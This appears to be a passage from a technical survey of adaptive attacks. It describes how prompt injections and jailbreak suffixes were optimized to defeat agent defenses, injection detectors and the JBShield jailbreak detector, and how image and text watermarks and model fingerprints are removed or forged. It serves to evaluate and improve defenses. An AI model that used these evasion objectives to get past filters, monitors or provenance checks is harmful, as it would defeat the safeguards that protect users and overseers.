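Gradient attacks can still do well if the tester fits them to the defense. Zhan and colleagues did this for eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark where the injection arrives in a tool's output. Their agents used two small open models that are now old, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Defense | Attack fitted to it |
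|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector, or a language model asked whether a text contains an attack | GCG with a second objective, to make the detector answer "no" |
| Perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text | AutoDAN, which builds a more readable string one token at a time |
| Paraphrasing of incoming text | Two strings, the second of which makes the paraphraser reproduce the first |
| Warning in the prompt, delimiters around tool output, repetition of the user's request, or fine-tuning on failed attacks | GCG run against the defended agent |

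The attack on detectors has the same structure as the joint objectives used against image detectors. It minimizes

$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}},$$

where the first loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the malicious tool and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. If the agent and the detector divide text into tokens differently, the attack alternates between the two losses, one step at a time.

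Without any defense or optimization, the injections succeeded in 56 percent of cases on Vicuna and 9 percent on Llama. Fine-tuning reduced the Vicuna rate to 12 percent. The fitted attacks succeeded in more than 50 percent of cases against every defense on both models. The fine-tuned detector flagged 61 percent of the original injections, but only 1 percent of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10 percent on Llama.

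Zhan and colleagues also ran GCG strings optimized without regard to the defense, and the results show how much a generic test would have missed. On Llama, those strings succeeded in 22 percent of cases against the perplexity filter and 8 percent against paraphrasing, compared with 61 and 54 percent for the fitted attacks.

The attacker in this study had white-box access to the agent and the defense, which few outsiders have. The strings targeted only the agent's first action, and they helped least with the second step of data theft, in which the agent sends out what it has collected. Zhan and colleagues didn't combine defenses or measure how much each one disrupted ordinary work.

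### Twelve defenses of four types

Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defenses and chose for each the version of the loop they expected to work best. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The next table gives the results for the agent defenses they tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack rates come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static column uses the benchmark's standard injection, and the last column counts only scenarios that the search broke.

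| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
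| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are prompting defenses, which add instructions and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's request. Repeating the request does little to stop these injections, because following them appears necessary to complete it. RPO, a prompting defense against jailbreaks, uses a protective prompt that its developers optimized against known attacks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98 percent of the time, and a gradient-based attack succeeded 96 percent of the time.

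Three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, but a reinforcement-learning attack broke it on every HarmBench request. StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded about 2 percent of the time against its 70-billion-parameter model. The search attack reached 96 percent against Meta SecAlign. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded against StruQ in every case, usually with text that imitated a message from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, which protected mainly against the fixed or weak attacks used in training. Later sections take up the separate problem of how far the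 test attacks overlapped with the training attacks.

Filtering defenses add a separate classifier. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard use small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The search attacker could see the filters' decisions and confidence scores. Its successful injections read like ordinary office notes about procedures or record-keeping, so a filter that flagged them would also flag many real notes. PIGuard was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded 71 percent of the time, and with it in place the agent completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its partial resistance if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

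The two remaining defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't return the key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it by redefining the task instead of canceling it. For example, when the task was to judge a message's sentiment, the attacker added an instruction to use that judgment as a clue to whether the message was spam. The second model still returned the key, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

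MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the tool output. If both runs call the same tool, MELON attributes the call to an instruction in the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search attacker with no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, because some of the texts it tried happened to work only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the method, it soon wrote injections that instructed the agent to do something harmless if it was summarizing. This raised the success rate to 95 percent, but MELON had already failed against the attacker without that knowledge.

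Results also depended heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios without any added defense, 47 percent with Spotlighting, and 81 percent with Protect AI. Static attacks always failed in all three setups, so they could not have shown whether a defense helped. Nasr and colleagues believe that more parallel runs would also break GPT-5 Mini almost every time, but they did not test this.

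Later work has found a smaller gap between static and adaptive results. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the best attack's success rate, averaged over defenses, rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the failures to two recurring causes. Some defenses evaluate each incoming text by itself without checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, and some training sets cover too few attack strategies.

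### People against the search program

Automated search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search program succeeded in 20 of them (69 percent), and the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all 29. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks cannot yet replace human testers.

However, this comparison favors people, because the human figure pools the attempts of up to about 500 participants per scenario, while the search program had one run of 800 queries. Search results vary so much that several runs would probably have raised the program's total. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the program. A tester who can hire only one expert may therefore do no better than with a search program, and should use both if possible. The main benefit of human attackers seems to come from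 many people trying different ideas.

Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of human submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3 percent against the same model without the filter. The two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of careless guessing, since PromptGuard can hardly have made injections easier, so the pooled result for each scenario is more informative.

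### What the twelve-defense study leaves open

The study doesn't rank the defenses, since a 98 percent rate for harmful answers on HarmBench and a 71 percent rate for tool calls on AgentDojo measure different things. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack separately for each defense. This is the right way to find weaknesses, but a lower rate may only mean that they chose a less suitable attack.

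Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail. They note that these defenses suit only some tasks and reduce what the agent can do. A fair test would use tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do next. The study therefore doesn't show that every kind of defense fails.

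### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke the jailbreak detector JBShield, designed a replacement and attacked that too. JBShield examines a language model's internal state as the model processes a prompt. It computes one score for how toxic the request appears and another for how much the prompt resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that an adaptive version of GCG had a zero percent success rate, but they did not describe the attack's objective in detail or publish the code.

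Derya and Sunar tested several attack objectives on Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests. Their first attack weakened only the model's tendency to refuse, which earlier research had traced to a single direction in its internal state. JBShield caught almost all attempts, and the attack succeeded 6.1 percent of the time. They then tried to lower JBShield's two scores. Giving both scores equal weight produced a success rate of at most 14.2 percent, because lowering one tended to raise the other. Targeting the toxicity score alone produced a success rate of 50.0 percent.

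The final attack combined the two ideas. It minimized

$$R(x) + s_t(x)^2,$$

where $R$ measures the tendency to refuse and $s_t$ is the toxicity score. The squared term exerts less and less pull as the score approaches zero, so the search can then concentrate on refusal. All the resulting prompts still looked like jailbreaks to JBShield, but none looked toxic, so it flagged none of them. The paper gives a success rate of 53.4 percent against the detector, and 30.7 percent when JBShield also altered the model's internal state to restore refusals. Recalibrating the detector with different amounts of data did not stop the attack.

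These percentages count only the prompts for which the search produced a suffix. The attack on toxicity alone produced 94 suffixes and the final attack 88, so each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. Attack success rate is usually measured over all requests, and by that measure the refusal term did not improve the attack against the detector. Either attack refutes the claim of zero percent.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the model's tendency to refuse at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. RTV flags a prompt if these numbers fit neither the usual pattern for harmless prompts nor that for openly harmful ones, which the model should refuse anyway. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield.

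They also designed two attacks against RTV that used full knowledge of its parameters. The better one succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this difficulty to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since suppressing refusal moves the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern, while evading detection requires moving them toward it.

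The repair is promising, but the test has several gaps. The attack runs averaged 514.5 steps out of a limit of 600, so many ended before the search had clearly stopped improving. The researchers tried five weights for the evasion term and chose the smallest, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Both attacks were variants of GCG. RTV caught only 58 percent of prompts from PAIR, an older method in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, so an attacker might do better to start from readable text. Derya and Sunar acknowledge the weakness against PAIR and say they tested only one model.

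### How defenders have responded

Chen and colleagues, who developed Meta SecAlign, have accepted the result. In the current version of their paper, they cite the search attack and write that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks." In their own earlier test on a different benchmark, GCG had a 47.1 percent success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model. In *Claudini* (2026), attack algorithms written by AI agents had a 100 percent success rate against the same model when the goal was to make it print a fixed word.

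Two of the developers then worked on a successor with a co-author of the twelve-defense study. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame the old training for two faults. It used weak, fixed injections, and it penalized the model for moving too far from the undefended version, even on injected inputs where the undefended version behaves badly. If $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ is the undefended model, the new training compares answers to an injected input with

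$$\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

which is how the undefended model would answer if the injection were absent. The developers know the clean input because they add the injections themselves. They also generate stronger injections during training, making up to 240 attempts per example against the current model.

The best evidence for SecPO comes from testing it against the search attack that had broken its predecessor. With 800 attempts per scenario, search succeeded in 8.8 percent of the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecPO, compared with 78.8 percent with Meta SecAlign's training and 81.3 percent with neither. The model completed ordinary tasks about as well as before. Chen and colleagues trained against PAIR and tested with other methods, including two searches and PISmith, none of which had a success rate above 13.3 percent.

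This is a serious adaptive test, and SecPO largely passed it. But the search attack came from the earlier study with the same settings, and apparently nobody redesigned it to target SecPO's weaknesses. White-box attacks fall outside the main threat model, and the defenders ran the tests. The agent also used Prompt Sandwiching throughout, so the 8.8 percent figure is for a combination of defenses. An independent team with time to study the model might find a better attack, as others did with Meta SecAlign.

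The largest current models also resist many attacks, but not all. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the maximum budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are hard to compare with earlier results, partly because many published attacks lack code that others can run.

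The defenses that have held up best don't rely on the language model to recognize an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a filter unusually well because the developer knew in advance what had to stay hidden. It is harder to write a rule for whether an assistant should send a particular email.

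CaMeL and Progent address that broader problem by restricting an agent's actions from outside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, it was still unknown in June 2026 whether such defenses would withstand a strong, optimized attack.

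## Building removers and forgers for watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden signal that a company puts into its model's images or text so that someone with the right key can recognize them later. A remover erases the mark while keeping the content useful, for example to pass off a generated photograph as real. A forger makes unmarked content pass as marked, perhaps to blame a company or one of its users for a picture they never made. A model fingerprint identifies the model itself, so its owner can recognize an unlicensed copy.

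### How a mark gets in and how a detector reads it

Some schemes add a watermark to a finished image. In HiDDeN, an early neural scheme that many others copied, an encoder network adds a faint pattern that carries a string of bits, and a decoder network reads the bits back. The developer trains the two networks together and damages the marked images before decoding, so the decoder learns to recover the bits from damaged images.

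Other schemes add the watermark while the model generates the image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually in a compressed representation called a latent, until a picture appears. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise. Gaussian Shading encrypts a message and uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one value in the noise. To check an image for either watermark, the provider runs the diffusion process backward (inversion) to estimate the starting noise, then compares the estimate with the pattern or message. Stable Signature instead alters the last stage of the model, which turns the latent into pixels, so that every picture carries the same bits.

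A text watermarking scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red words and makes the model favor the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A 200-word text with 140 green words is almost certainly watermarked.

### The arithmetic of a 64-bit mark

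Detection of an image mark works the same way. The usual assumption is that each bit decoded from an unmarked image agrees with the key by chance, like a coin toss. For a 64-bit key, the number of matches $K$ then follows

$$K \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(64, \tfrac12), \qquad \text{mean } 32, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{64 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = 4.$$

An untouched marked image matches on nearly all 64 bits, about eight standard deviations above the mean for unmarked images. The provider chooses the detection thresholds. *LiBRA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided test with a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent, which accepts an image as unmarked if it has between 22 and 42 matches and flags any other count.

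A remover facing this test has to change between 22 and 42 of the 64 bits. A forger who starts from an unmarked image with 32 matches needs 11 more. A stricter threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier. If the provider required at least 50 matches, the forger would need 18 more, but the remover would have to change only 15 bits. Fewer than one unmarked image in 100,000 would reach 50 matches by chance.

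The coin-toss model is an idealization, since a real decoder may favor some bits or make correlated errors. An evaluator should also run the detector on a large set of real unmarked images and count the false alarms.

### Compression, cropping and blur

Papers that propose watermarks usually report how well the mark survives JPEG compression, cropping, blur and noise. Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) call these tests necessary sanity checks in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, but warn that passing them does not imply security against an adaptive attacker. The distortions are static attacks, as defined earlier. Developers often train the decoder on the same distortions, and a blur filter alters the whole image regardless of where the mark is.

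Ye and colleagues compared such distortions with deliberate removal on 5,000 images watermarked with Stable Signature, which uses a 48-bit key. In the table, the "majority rule" flags an image if more than half the bits match the key. The last row gives the results expected under the coin-toss model for images that never had a watermark.

| Treatment | Average share of matching bits | Flagged by majority rule | Flagged by two-sided test |
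|---|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% crop | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimizing every bit away from the key | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Regeneration with an autoencoder | 66% | 91% | 41% |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 55% | 68% | 9% |
| WEvade-W-II (aims at a random bit string) | 50% | 42% | 2% |
| LiBRA | 46% | 0% | 3% |
| Never marked (theory) | 50% | 44% | under 1% |

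Some watermarking schemes fail even basic sanity checks. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) found in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* that Gaussian Shading is vulnerable to a 75-degree rotation. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that this weakness is general to watermarks embedded in the latent, because inversion can amplify small changes to the pixels.

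### Why an inverted mark is still a mark

The fourth row of the table shows a common mistake. The attack minimizes the decoder's agreement with the key and ends with nearly every bit wrong. It succeeded every time under the majority rule, but the two-sided test detected the mark in every image. An unmarked image would match all or none of a 64-bit key only about once in nine quintillion cases, so zero matches are as strong evidence of the mark as 64. No provider could use the majority rule, because it would flag almost half of all unmarked images, but a one-sided test with a sensible threshold also misses inverted marks.

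Ye and colleagues' attack, LiBRA, aims for the middle. The attacker has white-box access to the decoder and knows the key. Let $\bar c$ be the decoder's average confidence, over all bits, that the image agrees with the key. LiBRA adjusts the image's latent to minimize

$$(\bar c - 0.45)^2$$

plus penalties for visible change. If the average falls too low, the loss pushes it back up. On a 64-bit scheme called MBRS, the inverting attack left under 1 percent of the bits matching and the two-sided test flagged every image. LiBRA left 44.5 percent, or 28 to 29 matches, and the test flagged 5 percent. The images also kept more of their quality, because the attack stopped pushing once it had reached its target.

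The average confidence is only a stand-in for the number of matching bits. Ye and colleagues give the example of a 100-bit mark with 80 bits at confidence 0.55 and 20 at 0.05. The average is 0.45, but 80 bits match, which is far outside the accepted range of 37 to 63. In their tests, this mismatch affected at most 3 percent of images on any scheme.

An image that passes the test can still differ from an unmarked one. In the table, almost no LiBRA image had more than half its bits matching, while 44 percent of unmarked images should. If a provider collected 20 unmarked images from one account, the chance that none had more than half its bits matching would be below one in 100,000. An attacker could avoid this pattern by aiming for 0.50, which also evaded detection slightly better in Ye and colleagues' tests. A detector that also checked how widely the confidences were spread flagged 64 percent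 of LiBRA images, so the attacker's next version has to include that statistic in its objective.

LiBRA reportedly worked almost as well when a random bit string replaced the key, with 4 percent of images flagged. This result also needs an explanation, because a marked image already agrees with a random string on about half its bits, so the loss should be near its minimum before the attack begins. A referee would want to see the experiment's code.

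### A detector score below 0.1

The same mistake can go unnoticed when the measure is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen marked image higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector ranks the images no better than chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran Müller and colleagues' removal attack, which pushes the estimated noise toward its opposite. The AUC fell to 0.0000 for Gaussian Shading, 0.0121 for RingID, 0.0625 for ZoDiac and 0.0815 for ROBIN. An erased mark would give an AUC near 0.5, although Zhu and colleagues describe these marks as almost completely destroyed. At 0.0000, every attacked image scored below every unmarked one, so a provider who treated very low scores as suspicious could have caught them all. For the other three marks, treating low scores as the sign of a mark gives AUCs between 0.92 and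 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues know about this weakness, because their own scheme, ISTS, uses a two-sided detector, which raised its AUC against the same attack from 0.71 to 0.82. The near-zero values suggest that they scored the competing schemes with one-sided detectors, so part of ISTS's lead may come from the detector. A fair comparison would use a two-sided detector for every scheme and report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, ISTS detected only 18 percent of the attacked images.

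Zhu and colleagues also assume that the attackers in these tests don't know the ISTS algorithm, which places its mark according to the content of the picture. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the tests should include an attacker who knows the placement rule and tries to reproduce it.

### Removal and forgery need separate tests

A removal attack succeeds if the detector misses the mark in an altered copy of a marked image and the copy still looks like the original. A forgery succeeds if the detector flags an image that the provider never marked and the image is convincing enough to do harm. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with 100 pairs of images. The table shows the results, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, of two related attacks that use an image autoencoder and gradient descent.

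| Scheme | Marked images still detected after removal attack | Unmarked images accepted as marked after forgery attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% |
| RingID | 100% | 100% |
| Shallow Diffuse | 93% | 55% |
| ISTS | 85% | 37% |
| ROBIN | 58% | 29% |
| SEAL | 37% | 4% |
| Tree-Ring | 34% | 48% |
| ZoDiac | 4% | 42% |

The removal attack never worked on Gaussian Shading or RingID, but the corresponding forgery attack passed their detectors every time. The removal attack erased SEAL's mark in most cases, but SEAL was hard to forge. A paper that reports only removal results therefore doesn't show whether an outsider can falsely attribute an image to the provider. Resistance to removal may conflict with resistance to forgery, because a mark that survives heavy damage to an image may also survive an imperfect copy.

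### Surrogate keys

A remover who knows the watermarking algorithm but not the key can practice on other keys. The attacker generates surrogate keys, marks images with them, builds a detector for each, and tunes an attack until it works against keys it was not tuned on. The real provider sees only the finished image. If $x_{k'}$ is an image marked with surrogate key $k'$, the attacker looks for settings $\theta$ of an attack $A_\theta$ that minimize

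$$\mathbb{E}_{k'}\Big[D_{k'}\big(A_\theta(x_{k'})\big) + \lambda\, d\big(A_\theta(x_{k'}),\, x_{k'}\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{k'}$ is the surrogate detector's score, $d$ measures visible damage and $\lambda$ balances the two.

Lukas and colleagues developed the method for images. According to Aistov and colleagues, their optimized attacks did substantially better than fixed distortions. Diaa and colleagues extended the idea to text. They had a language model write several paraphrases of each marked text, ranked the paraphrases by quality and by whether a surrogate detector missed them, and trained the model to produce paraphrases like the higher-ranked ones. A paraphraser tuned against one watermark also evaded others it had not been tuned against.

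An attacker without access to the watermarking algorithm can still train a surrogate detector on examples. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, reports that changes optimized against such a detector often fool the real one, and that the same method can be used to forge watermarks. These attacks usually need many marked images, often with their unmarked originals. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count this requirement as a drawback in *Robust Watermarks Leak*, but anyone who can run the marking algorithm can make as many pairs as they need.

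### Regeneration

An attacker can use regeneration without knowing the watermarking scheme. The attacker damages the image slightly, usually with noise, and has a generative model reconstruct it. The model restores what images normally contain, so a faint watermark may not survive. In the Stable Signature table, one diffusion model reduced detection to 9 percent, though it altered the image far more than LiBRA did.

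Aistov and colleagues made regeneration more selective. They transform the latent into frequencies and replace only the low ones in a few channels, where they expect marks like Tree-Ring's to be. If $\hat z^w$ holds the frequencies of the marked image and $\hat y$ those of random noise or a regenerated copy, the selected frequencies become

$$\beta \hat z^w + (1-\beta)\hat y,$$

and the rest stay as they were. For each scheme they tried 20 combinations of channels and frequency range and kept the one that lowered detection most. The attack removed or substantially weakened most of the six marks they tested. Gaussian Shading resisted because its message is spread across the whole latent, so an attack aimed at one part leaves enough of it to read. The attacker needs the public model that made the image and the right to query the detector, but no gradients.

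### Estimating the mark from marked samples

If every image carries the same pattern, an attacker can average it out. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes a forger who takes $n$ marked images $I_w$ with their originals $I$ and computes

$$\hat w = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n \big(I_w^{(j)} - I^{(j)}\big).$$

Subtracting $\hat w$ from a marked image removes the mark, and adding it to another image forges one. Without the originals, the attacker can estimate the mark by comparing the average of many marked images with the average of many unmarked ones. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels across images, its average over 10,000 images has a standard deviation of half a level, which is small enough to reveal a constant shift of two or three levels.

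In Zhu and colleagues' tests, averaging images forged RingID perfectly but failed against Gaussian Shading, whose encryption gives each image different noise. An attacker can apply the same idea to text watermarks that use red and green word lists. *SoK* explains that an attacker with a large body of marked and unmarked text can learn part of the rule, then use more green words to forge the mark or fewer to evade it.

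Ba and colleagues present an attack that needs only one marked image and no access to the detector. They argue that schemes built to survive compression repeat their signal so widely that it leaks. The attack passes the image through an ordinary image-recognition network, picks out the internal channels that seem to respond to the mark, and searches for a small change that disrupts them. The same change, with its sign reversed, helps forge the mark on another image. They report a 60 percent gain in evasion over earlier methods. But they count an attack as successful whenever the share of matching bits falls below a threshold, so the figure may include marks with most of their bits flipped, which a two-sided test would catch.

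### Marking the image again

In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) removed image watermarks by adding new ones. They tested six watermarking schemes as attacks on eight schemes, using two sets of images. Applying StegaStamp, Pixel Seal or Video Seal a second time completely overwrote the first mark. Adding a ZoDiac mark to images marked with Tree-Ring or Stable Signature brought detection of the original mark close to zero. ZoDiac and RoSteALS were more resistant, and no second mark brought their detection below 50 percent.

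Overwriting a watermark removes it cleanly because a new random message agrees with the old key on about half its bits. The old detector therefore finds around 32 matches out of 64, just as it would on an unmarked image, and the remover doesn't risk inverting the mark by accident. Bulychev and colleagues found that overwriting reduced bit accuracy to the level of unmarked images for the three schemes that failed completely, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest regeneration attacks.

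The attacker has to know which scheme to apply. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the scheme from the image alone with 88 to 95 percent accuracy. The attacker also needs a working encoder, which is easy to get for published schemes but hard to get for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

The new message remains readable, so the attacker can claim to own the picture. This differs from forging the victim's mark, because the attacker's message does not match the victim's key. It becomes a forgery if the verifier only checks for any mark from the scheme, since anyone with the encoder can add one.

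### Forging from one marked image

Müller and colleagues showed how to forge marks in the starting noise from a single example, and *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes their two attacks. In reprompting, the forger inverts a marked image with a publicly available proxy model, estimates its starting noise, and generates a new picture from that noise with a different prompt. The mark comes along because it belongs to the noise. In imprinting, the forger keeps a chosen cover image and changes its latent $z$ by $\delta$, so as to minimize

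$$\big\| \mathcal{I}(z + \delta) - \hat z_w \big\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is inversion through the proxy model and $\hat z_w$ is the noise estimated from the marked image.

Success depends on how closely the proxy resembles the provider's model and how long the attack runs. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested imprinting on 100 cover images in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. The next table shows how often the detector accepted forged Gaussian Shading marks at a threshold set for one false positive in a million.

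| Provider's model | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20% | 74% | 94% |
| FLUX.1 | 0% | 43% | 88% |

Forgery of Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1 succeeded 88 percent of the time after 100 steps. The rate was still rising quickly at that point, so 88 percent probably understates the risk. An evaluator who stopped after 20 steps would have reported that the watermark could not be forged. Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 was much harder to forge, with a success rate of 14 percent after 100 steps.

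### The forger that Lee and colleagues left out

Lee and colleagues propose a detector for such forgeries. It compares the noise recovered from a suspicious image with a reference, measuring the angle between them and any local distortion. They argue that a proxy model never matches the provider's exactly, so it always leaves a trace. In their tests, the detector often separated genuine from forged images almost perfectly.

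They also describe Reforge, an attacker who knows about the detector. Reforge first purifies an image to strip its original mark, then imprints an estimated mark with the proxy model. They leave Reforge out of their comparison because of "prohibitive computational overhead and poor image fidelity", and state that their detector would catch it anyway. The passage gives no measurements of computational overhead, image quality or detection.

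Computing time could justify excluding Reforge if the threat model had set a limit and a trial run had exceeded it, but a small test seems to have been feasible. Lee and colleagues report that 100 steps of imprinting take 15 to 20 minutes per image on one graphics processor. At that rate, the imprinting they ran, on 100 covers for each combination of six schemes and five models, would take 750 to 1,000 hours. Imprinting 100 images for one scheme and one model would take 25 to 33 hours. Purification would add to that, though their reprompting attack, which inverts and regenerates a whole image, takes at most four minutes.

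Poor quality would be a better reason, but they haven't shown it. They expect lower scores on measures that compare the result with the original image. Those scores matter to a remover, who wants to keep a particular picture. A forger who wants to embarrass a company can choose any cover image, and the public never sees the undamaged version, so the relevant test is whether people find the forged picture believable. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) claims to forge marks with little computation and better image quality than imprinting. It also claims that the same process removes marks that others added after generation. This is not quite the same as Reforge, but it makes it harder to assume that cleaning and re-marking an image must be slow and visibly damage it.

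Reforge may not be the strongest adaptive attack on this detector. It adds a cleaning step but, unlike the joint attacks on image detectors, apparently doesn't include the detector's two measurements in its objective. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that including them could work. When the proxy and the provider's model were the same, increasing the imprinting steps from 20 to 100 lowered the detector's AUC on Tree-Ring from 1.000 to 0.978 for the angle and from 0.978 to 0.905 for local distortion. They consider identical models unrepresentative of real threats, but if a provider builds on a public model, every forger can use the same one. Their theoretical result shows that a mismatched proxy leaves some distortion, though they acknowledge that perfect separation isn't guaranteed in practice.

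*Reject and Report* (2026) shows that such a test is feasible. It proposes a watermark whose detector can report an image as forged, then tests it against forgers who know the construction but not its secrets. Forgers who tried to avoid the forgery alert got their images accepted at most 1.8 percent of the time, the rate for plain reprompting. Another forger, who had to guess which encoder the detector used, ran projected gradient descent on a public encoder to make the image's encoding resemble that of the marked source. After the developers added a light purification step to the detector, it accepted none of these forgeries. An attacker could next try to optimize through the purification, as Athalye and colleagues did with BPDA against PixelDefend.

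### Model fingerprints

An owner who wants to recognize copies of a language model can train it to answer a few secret questions with odd, fixed phrases. The owner can then ask a suspicious service those questions and count how many of the phrases it returns. Other fingerprints rely on quirks the model already has. Developers have mostly tested whether fingerprints survive further training, merging with other models or a changed prompt. Like JPEG compression of a watermarked image, these changes are not deliberate attempts to defeat the fingerprint.

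In practice, the attacker runs the copied model and can read every question and change every answer before it leaves the server. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues designed attacks for this setting, each tailored to a weakness in the scheme it targeted. They bypassed the ownership checks of all ten published schemes they tested while keeping the models useful to ordinary users.

The attacks can be simple because the host doesn't have to erase anything from the model. If the secret questions are strings of nonsense, the host can refuse to answer nonsense. If the owner looks for an exact phrase, the host can block the model's most likely next word whenever the model assigns that word an unusually high probability. If the owner asks 20 questions and requires 10 exact answers, the host has to disturb only 11 answers, and customers who never ask those questions lose very little. A fair test of removal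 must therefore measure both the owner's success rate and the quality of the host's answers to everyone else.

Attackers can also forge fingerprints. Someone who wants to claim another company's model can query it, record 20 unusual answers, and later present the questions and answers as a secret fingerprint, and all 20 will match. The match count is evidence of ownership only if the owner committed to the questions and answers before releasing the model, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash of them.

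## Having AI agents write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. This rules out one fixed attack but leaves open a program that picks a different attack for each defense. They also found that their attacks needed only published techniques, so such a program might break many defenses by recombining those.

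*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds attacks on defended image classifiers. The program has a library of attack algorithms, loss functions and ways to make a network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. It first tries these changes to the network with a standard attack and keeps the most useful one. It then tests many combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on a few images, discards the worst three quarters, and retests the rest on more images. The best combination becomes the first attack in a sequence, and the program searches again using the images where that attack failed.

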